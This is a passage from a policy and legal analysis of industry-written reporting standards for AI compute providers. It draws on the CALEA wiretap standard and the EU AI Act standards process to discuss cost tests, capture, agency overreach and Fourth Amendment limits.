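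The commission reviews each item using the tests the court applied to the FCC's order in 2000. It asks whether the item fits the statutory definition, whether there is a cheaper way to get the same information, and how the rule protects private material. It must also explain what is wrong with the industry's version.

The privacy test matters more for compute providers than it did for telephones, because the providers send their reports to the government every month without a court order. The government therefore automatically receives any information the commission adds to the standard.

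**Linked accounts.** On the earlier assumptions, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A customer could split the work among four accounts, each using about 17 million, and none of them would appear in a report. The deficiency is that an account name does not identify the customer when the same company is behind several accounts.

The providers would answer that "customer" means the account holder, much as the telephone industry said that "origin" meant a number. The agency has the better argument, because otherwise a customer could evade the law by opening four accounts. But the agency can get only information that is "reasonably available". A provider can match the payment and contact details it already holds, but it cannot easily find out who owns a shell company, and it cannot see accounts at a rival provider.

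The agency could do the matching itself for $2 million a year, so the providers' version would pay for itself in three years. The agency's version would also require the details of every account that rents AI chips, perhaps 40,000, though only a few dozen groups of accounts are likely to exceed the threshold together. The commission can require the addition and give both reasons for its choice.

The second request, for whether an account is training a large model, fits the definition on its face because the law includes the word "type", but it is hard to answer accurately. Suppose 40 of 1,000 accounts are training large models, and the providers can build a test from chip and network data that is right 95 percent of the time. The test would correctly flag 38 of the 40 and wrongly flag 48 of the other 960. The government would receive 86 names, more than half of them wrong.

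Such a flag, like the busy tone in the J-Standard dispute, arguably indicates something without identifying it. If the test were right 99 percent of the time, it would flag about 50 accounts and about 40 of those flags would be correct, a result that is much easier to defend. These figures also assume that nobody is trying to fool the test. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems researchers still have to solve.

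A cheaper option is to have customers declare their intended use when they rent the chips. Suppose this costs $5 million. It does not produce quite the same information, since a customer with something to hide will lie, but the provider could compare the declaration with its own data and report only the mismatches.

The privacy question is close. The test uses hardware measurements and never opens the customer's files. Lu argues that the government can probably require objective figures such as processing power and training time, but that demands for subjective assessments raise First Amendment problems. A flag falls somewhere between the two. Lu also warns that a provider may count as a government agent under the Fourth Amendment if it is made to search its customers' activity for the government, rather than just report what it already knows. The commission should probably require the declarations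 now and ask the association for measured error rates before requiring the flag.

The agency could say that training data helps show a workload's type, since a model trained on virus genomes differs from one trained on novels, but this stretches the meaning of "type" a long way. The request more clearly fails the test of whether the information is reasonably available. A provider cannot describe data it cannot read, and the three largest cloud companies offer encryption that keeps their own staff from reading what customers store. The $90 million would pay for new means of access, which goes far beyond the adjustments the FCC required of carriers, even under its generous reading of "reasonably available."

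Getting the information from developers would also cost much less. If 25 developers each spent $40,000 describing their data, the total would be $1 million. In privacy terms, training data is equivalent to call content, and forcing a provider to break its customers' encryption would invite the constitutional challenges that Lu describes. Lawmakers could reasonably require such descriptions in a law on developers, but they don't belong in a standard for compute providers.

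Only the $6 million item passes all the tests, so the relevant increase is 6 percent, plus 5 percent for the declarations. The providers would certainly quote 121 percent, the price of all three additions relative to the original standard's. The agency could produce an equally misleading low number by spreading that price over many runs. At $2 a chip-hour, a run of 69 million chip-hours costs about $138 million. Dividing the $121 million among 40 such runs would add about $3 million, or 2 percent, to the cost of each. By that test even the training data looks affordable, as the punch list did when the FCC spread its cost over millions of telephone customers.

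The commission still cannot use the three tests to decide whether 20 million chip-hours was the right threshold in the first place. That figure equals about 3 × 10^25 operations, so it already covers runs well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Lowering it to 7 million would cover runs of about 10^25 operations, along with many more customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The agency could petition for that change too, and the commission would have no principled way to decide unless Congress had specified which runs it wanted to know about.

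## Guarding an industry-written standard against capture and overreach

In the invented example, both sides argued honestly before a neutral commission. Real companies and agencies would also try to manipulate the process. An interested party captures a standard by shaping it to serve itself instead of the public. A government body overreaches when it uses the process to get more than the legislature granted.

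Companies can capture a standard because they know more about the subject than anyone else and have more money at stake. An agency can overreach because it has power over the companies outside the standards committee. A safeguard against one of these failures can therefore make the other worse. An agency with a veto could stop companies from weakening a standard, but it could also withhold approval until they added something Congress had left out.

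### How companies capture a standard

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape the regulation meant to restrain them. A rule may cost a few companies millions, while each member of the public has too little at stake to learn the details. Technical committees add to this imbalance because their work is slow and expensive.

JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, is a current example. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found 143 people who said online that they took part. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society groups. A multinational can send several people by joining the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous participant described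 hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, who turned out to "all have the same line manager".

This count is rough, because it includes only people who advertised their membership. The European Commission, the EU's executive, cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Both figures could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. But in written answers two months before the survey, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still had the majority.

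Technical knowledge can matter more than numbers on a standards committee. The TR45.2 committee assumed that carriers could not separate a packet's address from its content, and hardly anyone outside the industry could test that assumption. Compute providers would have a similar advantage if they said that a test for detecting AI training was unreliable, because a critic would need real customers' data to prove them wrong.

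Companies also tend to control the definitions because they often bring a draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page. Companies with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less they have to change.

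A definition can defeat a rule without looking like a loophole. Suppose a law requires providers to report any training run above 20 million chip-hours, and the providers' committee defines a run as one continuous job. Training a model for 29 days on 100,000 chips takes about 70 million chip-hours. A developer that stops once a week, saves its progress and restarts splits the training into five jobs, the largest 16.8 million chip-hours, so the provider reports nothing.

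### Providers that own part of their customers

Telephone carriers wanted a cheap standard but had little reason to care whether police caught a particular subscriber, whereas a compute provider may own part of the customer it has to report.

Alphabet owns both Google Cloud and the AI developer Google DeepMind, and has a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, and agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Later funding rounds may have changed these stakes. All three cloud companies also build their own models.

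Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The commission's staff reported in January 2025 that some of these partnerships gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue and a right to be consulted on the developer's decisions. The developers had also promised to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. If an oversight duty slows the developer down, a cloud company in this position loses both as an investor and as a seller of computing power.

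Compute providers are also few. A handful of cloud companies could settle a standard in private, whereas dozens of manufacturers and many carriers had to agree on the J-Standard. Small groups organize more easily around a shared interest, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had agreed on the best method or just the most convenient one.

However, the cloud companies compete, and each would probably like the government to know what its rivals are training. That motive weakens as they invest in the same developers, but it does not disappear. Smaller companies that only rent out chips have interests closer to those of the carriers. Providers already hold billing records, so a basic reporting standard should cost them less than new switch software cost the carriers. Overall, compute providers have more reason than the carriers had to protect particular customers, but less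 reason to resist a standard over its cost.

### How an agency gets more than the law gives it

The simplest way to capture a standards committee is by voting. Police agencies defeated the draft standard in the 1997 public ballots because each participant had one vote and the FBI could find more participants. An agency with many local branches, or allies in other departments, could do the same to any committee with open membership.

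Threats of enforcement work best when the law is vague. A company that cannot tell whether the statute requires a feature must weigh the price of adding it against the risk of a lawsuit. If the feature is cheap, adding it makes sense even if the company would probably win in court. The agency then has a feature that no legislator approved, and its place in the published standard makes it look like the industry's own idea.

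An agency may also have power over companies for unrelated reasons. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The Commerce Department, which would write the rules under most of the 2026 proposals, also controls exports of AI chips. A provider waiting for an export license may be reluctant to refuse an official's request for more data about its customers, even if nobody mentions the license.

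Informal pressure is hard to challenge because a provider that agrees "voluntarily" leaves no rule or order for a court to review, and its customers may never find out. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. That holding gives less protection to a customer whose provider quietly agrees to keep more records, because no one has punished the customer for speaking.

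Capture and overreach can also occur together. TR45.2 gave the FBI part of what it wanted on cell-phone location, hoping to save the carriers money elsewhere. Compute providers might similarly offer the government detailed reports on small customers in return for a definition that spares their largest partners. Neither side would then have reason to complain to a regulator.

### Europe's AI standards

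The closest current comparison is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in education, the workplace and the courts. It does not give compute providers the duties discussed here, but it relies on standards much as CALEA did. The legislature wrote general requirements, for example on risk management and human oversight. Before the Act passed, the Commission had already asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. If a company follows the resulting "harmonized standards", authorities presume it meets the requirements those standards cover (a "presumption of conformity").

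Unlike CALEA, the AI Act gives a standard no legal effect until the government has reviewed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that publication. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and explain the law to its members, but they cannot vote and do not draft the standards.

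This review has had some effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, scope and overlap. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard for AI management systems because the standard's idea of "risk" differed from the Act's. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, so the rejection probably disappointed some of them.

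The system's main weakness has been its slowness. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and they were due by August 2025, but the two bodies said they would not be ready until 2026, according to Euronews (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the bodies could skip the usual final vote and leave some comments for the next version.

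CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, on quality management, in July 2026, shortly before August 2, when the high-risk duties had been due to begin. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for comment only in May.

By then the EU had decided to wait. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, moved the start date for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products to August 2, 2028. Late standards were a major cause of the postponement. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers blamed them along with the lack of substitute guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the law.

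The episode shows that if a legislature postpones a duty whenever the standard is late, companies on the drafting committee that dislike the duty have a reason to work slowly. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone on JTC 21 delayed on purpose, and many companies wanted the standards so that they could prepare. In 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, subject to final deadlines. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which give companies less to gain from delay unless they expect another postponement.

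As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no current plan to write any. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance, so the fallback puts little pressure on the committee to work faster.

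The European Ombudsman investigated a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about secrecy and industry dominance, and found no maladministration by the Commission in a decision of November 25, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The decision does not settle whether companies have too much influence inside the committee.

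### Private bodies and public power

In the United States, a safe harbor for compute providers would also have to satisfy the Constitution. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission approved them. So private parties may help an agency if the agency keeps the final say.

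The Court applied this principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC makes carriers contribute to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, and a private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need. Challengers argued that the company was in effect setting the charge. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three because the company only makes recommendations and the FCC decides.

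This principle applies less clearly to Section 107 of CALEA. No official had to approve the J-Standard, but carriers could ignore it, whereas the coal companies of 1936 had no choice. An optional safe harbor is therefore probably constitutional. The constitutional risk would grow if a few large cloud companies wrote a standard that their smaller competitors had to follow.

As a simple precaution against capture, a compute law could let the reviewing agency open a case without waiting for a petition. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission a similar power over horse racing after a federal appeals court struck down the original law in 2022. Under that law a private authority wrote national racing rules, and the court objected that the commission could reject them only if they conflicted with the statute. The commission can now change the rules itself. To limit overreach, the agency should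 have to identify a deficiency in the standard before changing it, as the D.C. Circuit required of the FCC in 2000.

### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict searches that private companies make for their own purposes, but it does restrict those they make as government agents. The Supreme Court has given no complete test for this, and Lu describes three approaches in the lower courts:

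- The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends.
- The First Circuit also weighs how far the government instigated and controlled the search.
- The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled it, and whether the two cooperated. One "yes" is enough.

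A provider that totals its customers' chip-hours for billing clearly does so for its own purposes, so a law that makes it report those totals is asking for a business record. But if the law orders it to start testing every large workload each month for hidden AI training, which it has never done before, it would be hard to say that the company runs those tests for its own purposes.

Courts make the same distinction in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller*, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its customers' files. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have been safe, because it covered training that a provider knew about and did not require the provider to monitor customers.

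A court might well apply the Fourth Amendment to monitoring included in a safe-harbor standard, even though a provider need not follow the standard and could call the monitoring voluntary. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railroads to carry out but did not require. The government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results. A court would be more likely to treat a monitoring standard the same way if an agency had pressed the committee to include the monitoring.

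The finding would not make all monitoring illegal, but any search would have to be reasonable, which often requires a warrant. The risk is lower for usage totals because customers have weaker privacy rights in records they share with a company than in encrypted files.

The government may generally repeat a private search without a warrant but not go further. If software flags a customer and no employee checks the result, an agency that opens the customer's data may learn something the company didn't know. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have objected to such warrantless searches in cases about automatically flagged images or emails, while the Fifth and Sixth have accepted them. A compute standard should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask a judge for access.

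### Changing who votes and who attends

Many proposals for preventing capture start with balanced voting. Suppose TR45.2 had split the vote equally among the companies, the police, and a group representing privacy interests and telephone customers, with any two able to pass a measure. The 186 "no" ballots that the police reportedly gathered would have counted for no more than a third of the vote, so recruiting voters would have been pointless.

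Balanced voting might hardly have changed the text, however. The companies and privacy groups would have voted down the punch list, while the police and most companies would have approved location and whole-packet delivery, producing roughly the J-Standard. But if the committee had voted on the document as a whole, the police would have rejected it as too weak and the privacy groups as too broad, leaving no standard. Balanced voting would have worked only if the committee had voted on each feature separately and treated the results as final.

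It also requires someone to decide who belongs in each group. This would be harder for compute, because an AI developer is a compute provider's customer but may also be partly owned by it. The rules should count companies with significant ownership ties as one voter and require consultants to name their clients.

Seats for customers and civil society are easier to arrange, but they let outsiders follow the work and comment on it, not control it. Privacy groups objected to the location and packet provisions before the final vote in 1997, and the industry kept both, so a seat alone would probably not have changed the outcome. A paid engineer might have made more difference on packets, where the committee had accepted a technical claim with little study. A representative of telephone customers could also have asked what the core standard would cost, which nobody outside the industry examined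 until 1999.

The seats are of little use without money. The EU spends an average of about €2.6 million a year to help the three main consumer, environmental and labor organizations take part in standards work of all kinds. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with long processes and a lack of specialized skills. They also depend on the government for funding, which could make them less willing to oppose an agency's demands. Paying them from a fixed levy on providers would reduce that problem.

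### Publication and petitions

Congress required a CALEA standard to be "publicly available", but it didn't have to be free. Free access to the drafts and each side's proposals, including the FBI's rival document, would have mattered more than free publication of the finished J-Standard, which would have changed little because everyone who fought over it could get a copy.

European law has the same gap. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonized standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards it has already approved. It refuses to release working papers because, it says, disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. While a draft of the quality management standard was open for public comment in early 2026, the German standards body DIN (2026) offered copies from €149.80.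 Some standards bodies let people read drafts online for free, so the price may not have stopped anyone from commenting, but it would discourage a small group from studying a whole series of standards.

American courts have not required standards bodies to provide their standards for free. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let a nonprofit group post standards that governments had written into law. That ruling protects those who post a standard but does not make the publisher release it, and it may not cover a safe harbor standard that no law mentions by name. Congress could require free publication and pay the standards body for lost sales. If drafts are also published, participants may save their real bargaining for private conversations.

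In the European system, members of the public can comment on a draft standard, but only a national government or the European Parliament can formally object to an approved one. CALEA let anyone petition the FCC. Without this right, privacy groups could still have commented on the FBI's petition, but they could not have made the FCC rule on location and packets. They lost on both, so the right to petition did not fix the standard's privacy problems.

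Besides a deadline for rulings, the procedure needed the same cost test for every disputed feature, which would have made the FCC justify location and whole-packet delivery as carefully as the punch list. This would mean more work for the agency, and an opponent could file petitions just to create uncertainty. Congress could require each petition to identify a specific deficiency and propose a remedy, and it could keep the safe harbor in force until the agency rules.

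### A government fallback standard

If the industry misses a deadline, the government could supply a standard itself. In the CALEA dispute, the FBI would have had a strong reason to let the talks fail if that standard had been the bureau's own 1996 document, and so would the companies if it had been the industry's draft.

A better fallback would contain only what nobody disputes. By early 1997 the companies said they had agreed to about 90 percent of the functions the FBI wanted. If those functions had automatically become a safe harbor at the start of that year, manufacturers could have begun work almost a year before the J-Standard came out. The disputed features, which were the punch list, location information and packet data, would have gone to the FCC at the same time, and whoever wanted a feature would have had to argue for it. The companies could not have conceded location information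 to settle with the FBI, because the privacy groups' objection would have sent that feature to the FCC.

Either side could abuse this approach by disputing a feature just to keep it out. The agency would need the power to dismiss frivolous objections quickly, and enough engineers to check that the remaining parts of the standard work together. Congress would also have to make the fallback automatic, because an agency with a choice may not act, as the European Commission's reluctance suggests.

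### Expiry dates and uncontested parts

An expiry date makes people reconsider a standard even when nobody has the money or patience to petition. It would have done little during the main CALEA dispute, when the text was constantly being challenged, but it would have mattered after 2007, when carriers could keep relying on J-STD-025-B while the Justice Department's petition was pending at the FCC.

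An expiry date for the standard would create uncertainty for companies that have already bought equipment. As the date approached, an agency could also overreach by demanding new features in return for renewal. Congress could prevent most of this by applying the expiry only to equipment installed after that date and by extending the old standard automatically if the agency had not ruled on its replacement.

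Expiration dates suit compute standards better than telephone standards because AI chips and training methods change quickly. A limit in chip-hours could expire every year, because newer chips do more work per hour. Methods for verifying customers' identities could last longer.

A regulator that reviews the uncontested parts of a standard can catch flaws that none of the parties wants to raise. The FCC declined to reexamine those parts of the J-Standard. Nobody had named another deficiency, so a full review might have found nothing. But the FCC could still have examined whether intruders could misuse the wiretap system, which neither the carriers nor the FBI had made part of their dispute.

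The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in 2025 with about a dozen officials, so such a review doesn't necessarily require a large agency. But it takes time and may reopen compromises that companies have relied on, so it would be less disruptive before a standard takes effect than afterward. For compute, an agency could also run a practical test, such as hiring a team to train a model secretly and checking whether providers that follow the standard detect it. This would expose a bad definition even if every provider on the committee liked it.

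### Industry drafting or agency rules

The main argument for industry drafting is that companies know their own systems, which is why the FCC sent the J-Standard back to TR45.2 in 1999. The European Commission makes a similar point about conflicts of interest. Applying the rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. Industry drafting also partly separates the agency that wants information from the people who decide how much to collect.

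The argument for having an agency write the rules is that the public can hold it responsible. A federal agency generally has to publish its proposal, answer significant comments and defend its reasons in court, while TR45.2 did not have to do any of these. Agency rules also avoid the constitutional question about private power and don't require waiting for a committee to agree. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements, which is less time than TR45.2 spent waiting for the FBI to describe its interface.

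But an agency can be captured too. In a 2006 article, the political scientists Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on about 40 federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business groups wanted. Companies send more and better-informed comments, much as they send more engineers to a standards committee.

Compute providers' stakes in AI developers weaken the case for letting them define "customer" or "training run", since those definitions determine whose work the government sees. The stakes are less of a problem for measurement methods, which an independent team can test. An agency would still need engineers who understand large data centers well enough to judge those methods, and many people with that experience work for the providers.
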